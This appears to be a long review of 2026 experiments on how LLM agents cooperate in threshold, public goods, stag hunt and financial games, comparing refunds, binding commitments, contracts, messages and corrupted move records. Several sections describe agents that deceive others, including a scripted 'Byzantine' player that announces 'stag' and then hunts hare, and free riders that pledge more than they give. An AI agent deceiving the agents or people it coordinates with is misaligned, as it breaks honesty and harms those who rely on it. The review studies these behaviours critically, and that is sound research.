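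Removing a single model could also change the result. GPT-5.6 Luna won in the larger population at moderate and high risk when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was removed, and in the population of six at every risk level when Qwen3-235B was removed. At a 10% risk, the best strategy would have been to contribute nothing, but players couldn't learn it by imitation because no model played that way. They ended up imitating Qwen3-235B, whose players averaged 19.5 units when they could have had 36.

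Population size and group size also differ in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It reports that a bias toward cooperation survived payoff-based selection among 12 agents, and notes an apparent tension with Willis and colleagues. But its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent faces one partner at a time and can respond directly to that partner's behaviour. In a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing in protest punishes the other contributors as well as the free riders.

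### Selection between groups

Under the imitation rules above, users compare individual agents, but they could instead compare whole groups and copy the one with the highest total earnings. In the mixed game at a 90% risk, Qwen3-235B earned slightly more than its five Gemini partners, so users copying the best individual would adopt Qwen3-235B more widely. But the mixed group earned about 55 units in total, compared with about 120 for an all-Gemini group, so Qwen3-235B would disappear if users copied the best group.

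In *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (June 2026), Celiktemel and colleagues let agents' prompts evolve. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection, while group selection kept them prosocial.

Some selection between groups happens by chance even when users compare only individuals. In a small group, several Collective agents are sometimes placed together, do well and attract imitators. Willis and colleagues think this explains why 40% of users kept a Collective instruction in the linear game with groups of 4. In groups of 64, every group resembles the population as a whole, so selection between groups has little effect. The effect was also weak in the threshold game with groups of 4, where Collective users fell to 18%.

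One possible reason is that a group in a threshold game gets the highest total payoff when only just enough agents contribute to meet the threshold. With 64 agents and a threshold of 32, that means 32 agents hold back. Selecting whole groups would therefore favour a mixture of contributors and free riders, but would preserve it only if the copied group kept the same mixture. Copying only the member with the highest payoff would lose the mixture, because that member is a free rider.

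Agents that choose whom to imitate may consider group success as well as individual payoffs. *When groups attract* (2026) let language models choose between rules for copying successful individuals, copying successful groups, or weighing both. The models favoured the rule that weighed both, including when the prompt told them that they were contributors or non-contributors in a public goods game. In a separate test, models with an individual-oriented identity were less likely to act as contributors than models with a group-oriented identity or one that combined the two.

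## Refundable pledges and binding commitments among AI agents

Besides selecting which agents take part, an organiser can change the rules they play under. Refunds raised contributions in most experiments with people, and enforced sharing helped in one experiment where a refund didn't. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had groups of language models play three financial games, one of which refunds pledges, and then added three kinds of binding commitment.

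### A project, a bank and a borrower

In the crowdfunding game, each of 15 backers has one unit of money and can pledge it in any of nine rounds. Once the pool holds 14 units, the founder can launch the project, which pays backers 1.15 for each unit pledged. Backers get their pledges back if the project hasn't launched by the end of round 9, and they can also withdraw a pledge before then. Money in the bank earns 3% interest a round and pledged money earns none, so backers who pledge too early lose interest even if they get a refund.

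The bank run lasts 12 rounds, and its 15 depositors hold 15 units between them. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it pays for most withdrawals by selling, at 0.85, long-term assets that would have been worth 1.131 at the end. The bank fails once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units, because it can no longer cover what it owes.

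In the debt game, eight creditors have each lent one unit to a borrower whose assets pay out between rounds 4 and 7. The loans fall due in pairs, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan by a round. To repay anyone early, the borrower has to sell assets at 70% of their value. Any two repayments before round 4 make the borrower insolvent.

All three are threshold games, because the group succeeds only if enough agents put their money in or leave it there. Fu and colleagues ran each game five times in self-play with each of seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table shows payoffs per unit for an agent that stays in. The failure payoffs follow from the rules for selling assets.

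| Game | What success takes | Payoff if the group succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdfunding | 14 of 15 backers in the pool at once | 1.15 | 1.00, with interest lost | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| Bank run | About 6.5 of 15 units never withdrawn | 1.11 | At most 0.84 | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Debt rollover | No more than one repayment before round 4 | 1.15 | About 0.80 | 6 of 35 (17%) |

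### What the contrast says about refunds

The crowdfunding projects usually launched even though they needed nearly everyone to pledge, while the banks usually failed even though they could survive losing more than half their deposits. This fits the idea that refunds remove fear. A backer whose project fails gets the pledge back, but a depositor who stays in a failing bank loses a lot. If depositors had to choose once between staying and leaving, they would need to think the bank at least 59% likely to survive for staying to be worthwhile.

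But Fu and colleagues never ran the crowdfunding game without its refund, and it differs from the bank game in many other ways. Their explanation is that hesitation does less damage in crowdfunding. A backer who waits doesn't shrink the pool, but a depositor who withdraws forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, which gives the other depositors more reason to withdraw.

The way agents chose their moves may have added to the contrast. In each round, they gave a probability of acting, and a program drew the move, so even small chances of withdrawing or pledging added up over the game. If every depositor reports a 10% chance of withdrawing in each round, each has only a 28% chance of still being in the bank at the end, and with equal deposits the bank fails about nine times in ten. If every backer reports a 30% chance of pledging in each round and nobody withdraws, the crowdfunding project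 launches 88% of the time.

The bank-run prompt also contained a reminder that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds "may indicate elevated risk", and the crowdfunding prompt had no such warning.

The crowdfunding game also rules out free riding, because only agents that pledge get the reward. This makes it close to a stag hunt, where the main obstacle is fear that others won't contribute and a refund should work best. A high launch rate in this game is weak evidence of how well refunds would work for a flood wall, which also protects people who don't pay.

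The refund also does not cover the interest a backer loses while a pledge is held. A unit pledged in the round of the launch returns 1.15, compared with about 1.06 from two rounds of interest. If the pledge has to wait three more rounds for the launch, the interest would have been worth more than the reward. A backer who pledges in round 1 and never withdraws ends a failed campaign with 1.03 instead of 1.34. Backers therefore still have some reason to fear a failed campaign, though they can limit the loss by withdrawing.

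Running the crowdfunding game without the refund would test its effect directly, as would giving the bank's depositors insurance.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, came closer to testing a refund bonus. They had models replay an experiment by Cason and colleagues in which two investors decide whether to fund an invention that may be good or bad. The invention is funded only if both invest $1. If only one does, that investor gets the dollar back, plus another dollar if the invention came with a bonus. In one condition the inventor, who knows the invention's quality, chooses whether to offer the bonus, and in the other a random draw decides. Cason and colleagues found that good inventions got funded more often when the inventor could choose.

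GPT-4o produced the opposite result when it had only the original instructions. Its inventors seldom offered a bonus, while the random draw gave one to about half of the good inventions, and its investors liked bonuses from either source. It matched the human result only when the prompt also gave an overview of the experiment and told it to work out the probabilities and compare expected payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the overview, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human result with the original instructions alone.

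GPT-4o's reversal suggests that a refund bonus attracts language-model investors. In the random condition, some inventions drew a bonus and others didn't, which would allow a direct test, but Kong and colleagues compare only the two conditions. The ordinary refund was always in place. No study of language-model agents seems to have tested a refund, a rebate or a refund bonus by adding or removing it while keeping the rest of a threshold game the same, so for now the evidence on all three comes from people.

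### Three ways to commit

Fu and colleagues varied whether agents could bind themselves. They compared three schemes with the original games. They call the bank, the borrower or the founder the "central player".

With *paid commitments*, the central player offers to pay chosen agents for staying in or pledging. An agent that accepts can't leave for the agreed period and gets paid only if the group succeeds. Everyone sees the total promised, which counts as a debt of the central player. The central player can also show selected agents certified details of who accepted what.

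With *unpaid agreements*, the central player asks for the same commitment but offers nothing in return. Agents that sign can leave by giving one round's notice. They see the total committed under their agreement, and the central player can choose to show it to others.

*Coalitions* let the agents organise themselves. An empty coalition exists from the start, and any agent that joins locks its money. Members see who else has joined, how much each has committed and who has asked to leave, and a majority of them can vote to show the total to outsiders. An agent must give advance notice to leave (three rounds in the bank run) and can't rejoin.

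A program enforces every commitment and certifies every figure, so agents can withhold information but can't lie. In the table, welfare efficiency also counts the central player's payoff.

| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdfunding, successes out of 35 | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Crowdfunding, welfare efficiency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
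| Bank run, successes out of 35 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Bank run, welfare efficiency | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Debt rollover, successes out of 35 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Debt rollover, welfare efficiency | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Every scheme raised the success rate in every game, and the gains were large in the bank run and the debt game. The ranking of the schemes is much less certain. For instance, the bank survived 25 times with unpaid agreements and 26 times with coalitions. Each model played each game five times under each scheme, so a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%.

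The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of scheme. In the bank run and the debt game, the two GPT models succeeded in 10 of their 60 runs with commitments, while the other five models succeeded in 120 of 150. A model could also do well in one threshold game and badly in another. Both GPT models launched the crowdfunding project every time they could make commitments. DeepSeek's groups kept the bank from failing in every run, whatever the rules, but they failed in all 15 debt runs without a coalition.

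Harder conditions didn't always lead to worse results. When Fu and colleagues lowered the returns on the bank's assets, GPT-5.6 Terra agents saved the bank in all five runs with paid commitments and all five with unpaid agreements, compared with two of five for each under the standard conditions. The difference may be due to chance, or the greater danger may have made the agents more willing to commit.

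### When commitments lock money in for nothing

Claude Sonnet 5 launched the crowdfunding project in all five runs with paid commitments, but never with unpaid agreements, with coalitions or without commitments. Paid commitments had a higher overall launch rate than the unpaid schemes only because of this model. Among the other six models, projects launched in 29 of 30 runs with paid commitments and in all 30 runs with each of the unpaid schemes.

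Sonnet's result also depended on the numbers in the game. With a goal of 12 units, a higher reward and lower interest, the project launched in two of five runs with payment, five of five with unpaid agreements and three of five with coalitions. With a goal of 15, a lower reward and higher interest, it never launched under any rules. There is little reason to think payment has a general advantage in getting projects launched.

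Sonnet's groups launched the project in all five games with payment, but this did not make them richer. Their welfare efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.63 without commitments, presumably because pledges sat in the pool for several rounds before the launch. A group that never pledges earns interest for the whole game and scores about 0.64, which suggests that Sonnet's groups left nearly all of their money in the bank when they had no commitments. They scored 0.59 with coalitions and 0.48 with unpaid agreements, where money sat in the pool and the project never launched.

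All three schemes bind an agent as soon as it commits, even if few others have. A commitment that took effect only once enough agents had made it would avoid this waste. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) proposes the same condition for open letters. An administrator keeps the signatures private, publishes them together if enough people sign, and destroys them if too few do. A backer coalition could likewise leave its members' money in the bank until it had 14 members. Fu and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

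### Does communication beat payment?

Fu and colleagues conclude that "communication trumps compensation", because the unpaid schemes had higher average welfare in all three games. More agents also committed in the first two rounds under these schemes, with 57% doing so under unpaid agreements and 60% in coalitions, compared with about 30% when the central player paid.

The experiment can't separate the effect of communication from that of commitment, though. Agents in the unpaid schemes got certified information and a lock together, and no group got the information without the lock. Paid commitments also came with some disclosure. According to an appendix to the paper, the schemes combine contracts with more timely information, and a possible control would keep all agents equally well informed. Agents can't send one another messages of their own in any of the schemes.

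Locked deposits alone could explain most of the rescues in the bank-run scenario. The bank survives if about 6.5 units stay. Locked deposits reached an average of 8.9 units with payment, 10.2 with unpaid agreements and 11.9 with coalitions, so in a typical run the bank would have survived even if every other depositor had left. These averages cover only the runs still going at each point, so they may leave out some of the worst runs. Depositors who stayed out of the coalition still reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing each round. If all 15 depositors had behaved that way for 12 rounds, about 93% of them would have left.

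Information may have mattered too. Without any commitments, the average reported chance of withdrawing rose toward 53%. One Sonnet depositor that hadn't signed the unpaid agreement put its own chance at 5%, and said this was because others had locked in 5.6 units and nobody had withdrawn. The comparison between 20% and 53% is rough because a run's last value stayed in the average after the run ended, and most runs without commitments ended in a bank failure.

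Crowdfunding projects launched in round 1.3 on average with coalitions and in round 3.4 without commitments, but part of that gain could come from the form of the question. Without commitments, a backer gives a probability of pledging, and an average of 42% of the backers had pledged after the first round, for a pool of 6.3 units. With coalitions, a backer answers yes or no to joining, and joining pledges its unit at once. An agent that would have reported a 60% chance of pledging might answer yes.

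The payments came out of the central player's own resources, which were small. If nobody withdraws, the bank has about 1.5 units more than it needs to pay its depositors, and the borrower has about 0.5 units more than it needs to pay its creditors. Promising each creditor more than about 0.06 would therefore make the borrower insolvent immediately. An outside sponsor could pay more without weakening the group, but nobody has tested this.

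The payments were also due only if the group succeeded, so unlike a refund bonus, they were worth least to agents that expected failure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether compensating agents for failure would work.

Payment did change who gained. Averaged over the three games, paid commitments raised the share of their possible payoff that depositors, creditors and backers received from 0.40 to 0.69, while the central player's share stayed at 0.35. The central player's share reached 0.62 with unpaid agreements and 0.67 with coalitions. A central player such as a bank or founder would therefore have reason to prefer the unpaid schemes, regardless of why they worked.

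### Committing early

Groups succeeded 82% of the time when more than 45% of their members committed within the first three rounds, compared with 37% when no more than 10% did. Timing matters in the debt game, where 26 of the 29 failures without commitments came before the borrower's first assets paid out. Fu and colleagues think early commitments give the remaining agents confidence before withdrawals start to trigger more withdrawals.

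That may be right, but the figures show only a correlation. Runs without a commitment scheme count as having no early commitment, so part of the gap comes from whether a run had a scheme at all. The correlation remains when those runs are left out. In the bank run, success then rises from 58% among groups with the least early commitment to 91% among those with the most.

Some of the remaining link between commitment and survival is arithmetic. The bank survives if depositors leave in about 43% of the money, so a group that locks in more than 45% and keeps it there can't fail. Some of the link may come from differences between models, because a model that readily joins a coalition may also seldom withdraw money. Groups that collapse in the first few rounds also have little time to commit. An experimenter could test whether early commitment changes what other agents do by locking in a randomly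 chosen number of agents at the start and observing the rest.

### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues let agents write the terms themselves. Their four main games, including a three-player linear public goods game, are small dilemmas in which self-interested players have no reason to cooperate in a single round. They tested every combination of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

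A *contract* sets payments between players that depend on what each one does. A *mediator* is a trusted program that players can delegate their move to. Its plan is public and depends on how many players delegate, so it can cooperate if all of them do and protect the others if one doesn't. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes went forward. Players could still refuse the winning contract or decline to use the mediator.

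The table compares these with a single game and with repeated games against the same partners. In the first two columns of results, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everyone does. The last column gives the average payoff in a two-player stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as an extra check.

| | All four dilemmas | Public goods game | Stag hunt (best is 5) |
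| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Played once | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3.67 |
| Played repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.33 | 4.79 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.47 | 4.71 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4.33 |

Contracts worked best in the dilemmas, while payments helped little in the financial games, probably because the obstacles to cooperation differ. In a linear public goods game, a player gains by not contributing, and a payment can offset that gain. In the financial games, a depositor who expects the others to stay already wants to stay, so it needs assurance that they will. Results from the stag hunt, where players also need assurance, fit this explanation. Contracts helped less in that game than anything else tried, including two schemes that showed players their partners' past behaviour.

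In the stag hunt, four of the six models averaged 4.7 with contracts, up from 3.8 without them. The other two, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, averaged 3.5, about the same as without contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

Mediators did noticeably worse than contracts in the three-player game. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate when they should have, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one agent that doesn't delegate. A mediator could be more useful in a threshold game, where it could pick three of five identical agents to contribute. The dilemmas in this experiment didn't require such a choice, because the goal in each was for everyone to cooperate.

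In simulations by Willis and colleagues, payoff-based imitation drove out most contributors. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a similar process and found the opposite effect when agreements were in place. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With mediators or contracts, it rose to about 1, because models that handled the agreements badly lost users. When the rules reward cooperation, selection for higher earners can benefit the group.

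An agreement can also do harm if it covers too little. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, paying with chips that the other copy might hold. Without contracts, the agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they did not fulfil about a third of those promises. When they negotiated a contract that a program then carried out, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

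The benefit disappeared when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model judged what it covered. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Both types of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the agents still had to trade for the rest. With ordinary-language contracts, they completed half as many of these further trades, and when they turned one down, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary.

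## Messages between agents, true and false

Agents in the financial games couldn't lie, but most messages between agents can be false. Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. Cheap talk has often helped groups of people. It has also helped language models, but mainly in stag hunts, where players have little reason to lie.

### One word before each move

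Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3 each. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three others will do the same is at least 30%, or about 67% for each of them. In some games, each agent broadcast one word of its choice to the group before anyone moved.

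Four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time with them. In groups made up of pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100% with messages, and the average score over three rounds rose from 17.9 to the maximum of 30.

Sources disagree on the first of these results, though every reported figure is far above zero. The paper's published abstract gives 48.3%, but El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) cite it as 96.7%, about twice that, in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, a follow-up that shares an author. They also reran the game with the same four models, and all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds when everyone could send messages.

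The word "stag" worked best, and it made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt" at first. Madmoun and Lahlou think these worked less well because they don't name a move. "Hunt" is especially unhelpful because it appears in both moves, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare". Agents could see the words from earlier rounds, which helped them settle on one.

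The word is also easy to believe in this game, because an agent that hunts a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by tricking them into hunting the stag. An agent that plans to hunt the stag needs the others to believe it. In the five-player game that needs three contributors, a free rider benefits when others contribute, so it may gain by falsely promising to contribute. One shared word also can't settle which three should contribute, so the result applies best to games that need everyone to cooperate.

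Part of the gain may come from the prompt. Agents that could send messages were told to send one that would help them coordinate with the others, an instruction missing from the silent games. Testing a group that received the instruction but could send only meaningless words would show how much the messages themselves contributed.

### Steadier play in pairs

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested one-sentence messages on a much larger scale. They ran 19,200 ten-round games in which copies of four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played in pairs. The pairs played a stag hunt and three other two-player games. In this stag hunt, a hare hunter earns 3 if the partner hunts the stag and 1 otherwise, so a hare hunter can gain by deceiving the partner.

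Depending on the game, messages still raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, and each player earned 0.4 to 1.0 points more per round, where the highest possible payoff was 5. Agents also changed their move from one round to the next less often, 19% of the time with messages compared with 64% without.

Much of this change came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which switched moves in more than 90% of rounds when they couldn't send messages. They did so even in a game where one move is always better, so the switching wasn't strategic. Messages reduced it by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only about 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B. In the stag hunt, Falcon's switching hardly changed. Some of the benefit of messages may therefore come from reducing constant switching, which other models don't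 do.

### When messages lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also found a case in which more cooperation left agents poorer. Four agents played a linear public goods game in which they could punish one another after each round. A player who spent 1 token on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. With a low multiplier, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered payoffs.

The contributions can't explain the loss, because each token contributed increases the group's total whenever the multiplier is above 1. Players presumably lost more through punishment. At the game's standard multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, while a token spent on punishment removes 4, which cancels the gain from almost seven contributed tokens. Messages might encourage punishment by creating promises that players can break, though the result doesn't establish this.

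With a multiplier of 4, messages raised cooperation among OpenAI models from 0% to 100%, and payoffs more than doubled. But in a group of four, a player who contributes a token gets a full token back at this multiplier, so the messages only had to persuade agents to help one another at no loss to themselves.

Advice that was accurate for one game can also mislead agents in another. In the same study, some agents first played simpler games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote short lessons from each game into their prompts for the next. One lesson was that defecting immediately is best in a public goods game with no punishment or communication. The agents then played a game with punishment. The full series of lessons reduced their payoffs by 27.4%, and Madmoun and Lahlou call this effect "learned pessimism".

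### Promises with numbers

To reach a total, a group needs to know more than whether its members are willing to contribute. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, studies a game in which contributions earn nothing until the group has paid for a costly first phase.

The study compared two small models. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free riding and stayed stuck in the first phase, while groups of Llama3-8B got through it. Commitments to a specific amount made cooperation considerably higher and steadier, but vague slogans helped only a little. Mixed populations were more likely to get past the first phase, and outside incentives could fail during that phase, when resources were scarce.

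Numerical pledges help because agents can add them up. Suppose five agents need 15 tokens and pledge 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The total is 13, so everyone can see before contributing that the group is 2 short. After the round, they can also check who contributed what they pledged. If all five instead write that they believe in teamwork, nobody learns whether the group will reach 15.

The evidence that reasoning leads to free riding is weaker. The study describes Qwen as the better reasoner and Llama as the more intuitive model, but they also differ in training and in other ways, so comparing them can't show that reasoning caused the free riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that reasoning models cooperated less across six games, but comparisons of the same model with and without extended reasoning have found little difference. Free riding also isn't always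 rational before the threshold is reached, because an agent may earn more by contributing if its contribution decides whether the group reaches it.

Agents can pledge exact amounts and still doubt that others will keep their pledges. In a public goods game in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), several agents pledged 15 tokens each, but a sixth pledged only 12, because free riders could promise 15 and then give less. If the group needed 15 from everyone, the lower pledge would leave it 3 tokens short even if all six kept their word. An honest low pledge is still more useful than a broken high one, because it gives the others a chance to make up the difference.

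### How much confidence an agent needs

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied what happens when agents can't rely on the public record. Groups of two, three or five copies of a model played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. The hunt succeeds if at least M agents hunt the stag. A stag hunter gets 4 points if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while a hare hunter always gets 2. Agents moved in turn, and each saw the earlier agents' moves and short explanations.

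As before, let K be the number of other agents who join. An agent that joins gets 4 if at least M − 1 others do, so joining is at least as good as taking the safe 2 when

4 × P(K ≥ M − 1) ≥ 2, or P(K ≥ M − 1) ≥ 1/2.

For joining to be worthwhile, the hunt only has to be at least 50% likely to succeed if the agent joins, and the agent's choice doesn't have to decide the outcome. As in the crowdfunding game, agents who stay out get no share of the reward, so only fear that the hunt will fail can keep them from joining.

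Now suppose there are five agents, and each of the other four joins independently with probability q. If all five are needed, the condition is q⁴ ≥ 1/2, so q must be at least 0.84. If three are needed, at least two of the other four must join, and the condition is 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³ ≥ 1/2, so q must be at least about 0.39.

| Agents needed, out of five | Lowest probability at which joining pays |
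| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 |

An agent can have reason to join a hunt that needs three of the five agents even if it expects most of the others to stay out, but when the hunt needs all five, even an 80% chance that each of the others will join isn't enough to justify joining.

Liu and colleagues estimated q from the share of visible moves that were "stag", and compared the resulting advice with the agents' choices. The simplest version of this rule matched 83% of choices, and versions that also used earlier rounds matched about 85%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the match was only about 62%. The higher matches don't show that the other models did the calculation, since agents that usually join will often match a rule that usually recommends joining. The rule isn't always best for agents who move in turn. If the hunt needs three agents and two have already joined,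 the next agent knows that joining will succeed.

### When the wrong move counts

To corrupt the record, the simulator picked some agents at random and reversed their moves in every round. If a corrupted agent chose stag, the others saw "hare", along with a new explanation to match. The simulator also used the reversed move to decide whether the hunt succeeded. Agents didn't know how many of them were corrupted, or which ones.

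The table shows what happens in a group of five that needs three stag hunters, if all five choose stag.

| Corrupted agents | Stag moves that count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (20%) | 4 | Success |
| 2 (40%) | 3 | Success |
| 3 (60%) | 2 | Failure |
| 4 (80%) | 1 | Failure |

When more than 40% of its agents are corrupted, a group fails if everyone tries to cooperate. With four corrupted agents, a group can succeed only if at least two of them choose hare, which the simulator then changes to stag.

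The results follow this arithmetic. With one corrupted agent, groups succeeded 97% of the time. With four, they succeeded 12% of the time, although the agents' original moves would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the fall therefore came from the simulator reversing moves, not from agents choosing to cooperate less.

Agents did become somewhat less willing to join. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the moves it could see were "stag" than when none were. This is only a correlation, and Liu and colleagues had no groups of five without corruption for comparison. At 80% corruption, the simulator also reversed the moves of four of the five agents in each group, so the 78% figure mostly reflects the choices those four made before the reversal.

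That one uncorrupted agent often kept choosing stag for too long. At 80% corruption, it earned an average of 1.44 points a round, less than the 2 it could have earned by always hunting hares. It would have averaged 3.03 if everyone's original moves had counted, so it must have chosen stag more than half of the time. The prompt may have encouraged this by giving agents the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium.

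The "hare" that other agents saw was not what the agent had chosen, but it was the move that counted, so agents who responded to it were using accurate information. The experiment therefore doesn't really test lying. A test of lying would need to show a false move but count the real one.

In another test, the simulator replaced corrupted agents' moves with random ones instead of reversing them. Groups succeeded 82% of the time in the first round, compared with 61% under reversal, but the difference had disappeared by the third round. Random moves do less harm to a cooperative group. If all five agents choose stag and four are corrupted, the hunt always fails with reversed moves but succeeds 69% of the time with random ones.

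### A player that lies

El Mir and colleagues tested lying in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, with the same one-word messages and four models. They replaced some agents with a program that always said "stag" and then hunted a hare. Computer scientists call such a participant *Byzantine*, after a problem about generals who must agree on a plan when some may be traitors. Each game lasted five rounds, and each condition had 20 games.

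The hunt needs all four agents, so one constant liar guarantees failure whatever the others do. The success rate was therefore bound to be 0% for every model. How often the other agents kept hunting the stag is more informative.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One agent that lies about half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
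| One constant liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two constant liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

When one agent always lied, the others chose stag less than half the time in the second round, but many kept choosing it even though the hunt could never succeed. The agents other than the liar averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they would have earned by always hunting hares.

After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 always switched to hares for the rest of the game, while Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The two models that always switched earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for the two that usually didn't. In the fifth round of one game, after four failures, Qwen chose stag again, writing that the others' words showed a strong intent to cooperate.

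El Mir and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" on models that behave more cooperatively, though they can't say whether training caused the behaviour. The label is too favourable, because hunting a stag that can't be caught helps nobody. They also conclude that agents detect the betrayal within one round. That seems true of Mixtral, but across all the experiments, Qwen and Llama mentioned a betrayal in only 16 to 21% of their written reasoning, so they may often have missed it.

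Agents can also become suspicious when none of them has lied. When El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the models with GPT-4o, GPT-4o sometimes hunted a hare in the first round. In one game, its stated reason was that the others had all said "stag" but had capitalised it differently, which might be a sign of uncertainty.

The effect of lies on choices is clearer with the agent that lied only about half the time, because success was still possible. If the other three had always hunted the stag, they would have succeeded in about half of the rounds and averaged 5 points each. Instead, they succeeded in 12% of rounds and averaged 2.37 points, less than the 3 points for hunting hares.

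A simple calculation shows why the group couldn't keep cooperating. If the liar hunts the stag half the time, another agent should join only if there is at least a 60% chance that both of the remaining agents will. That requires each of those two to be about 77% likely to join. After the first round, the rate was at most 62%, so even agents who might have tolerated the liar had reason to doubt that the others would join. They also didn't know how often the liar would cheat, which made it harder to justify continuing to hunt the stag.

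These figures are less certain than results from 20 independent games per condition would be, because El Mir and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and many games were nearly repeats. Requiring all four agents to join also maximizes the harm a single liar can do. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, groups of five that needed only three stag hunters still succeeded 97% of the time when one member was corrupted. Having a spare member protects a group against a liar, just as it does against a member who contributes too little.

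### Knowing that some messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see, this time with no liar in the group. In some games, each agent saw messages only from its two neighbours. In others, one central agent saw everyone's messages, while the rest saw only the central agent's. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag.

| Messages each agent saw | Agents told what they could see | Agents not told |
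| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because agents worried about what they couldn't see, not because they didn't receive some messages. They warn that telling agents how their network is structured can harm coordination.

The compared games also differed in other ways. Agents who knew about the limits got an extra prompt to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could have made them suspicious. In the games where the prompt didn't mention the limits, it also left out the number of players, and the record of earlier rounds omitted the players an agent couldn't see, so an agent that saw two others could have taken them for the whole group.

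The top row suggests that these other changes mattered, because success differed by 30 percentage points even though every agent saw every message in both versions. Telling agents about the limits without asking whether cooperation is safe would be a fairer test. Until someone runs that test, the results are a poor reason to hide a network's structure from its agents, especially because an agent that doesn't know about other players can't watch for liars among them.

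## Letting agents see what the others did

Agents that can't trust one another's messages may still learn from one another's past moves. Many of the earlier experiments showed every agent the full record of those moves. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much of that record each agent saw. In their threshold game, groups earned more when agents saw none of the others' moves than when they saw all of them.

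### A project with a hidden threshold

Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, played for 20 rounds and couldn't send messages. In each round, an agent could put 0 to 20 tokens into a shared project and keep the rest. The project paid nothing until the group had contributed 800 tokens in total. After that, it paid the group 400 tokens, or 40 per agent, in every remaining round. The prompt didn't give the threshold, but after each round all agents learned how many tokens were still missing.

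Ilami and Heydari measured welfare as the group's total earnings, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The table applies these rules to groups whose members all give the same amount, assuming the reward starts in the round after the group reaches 800.

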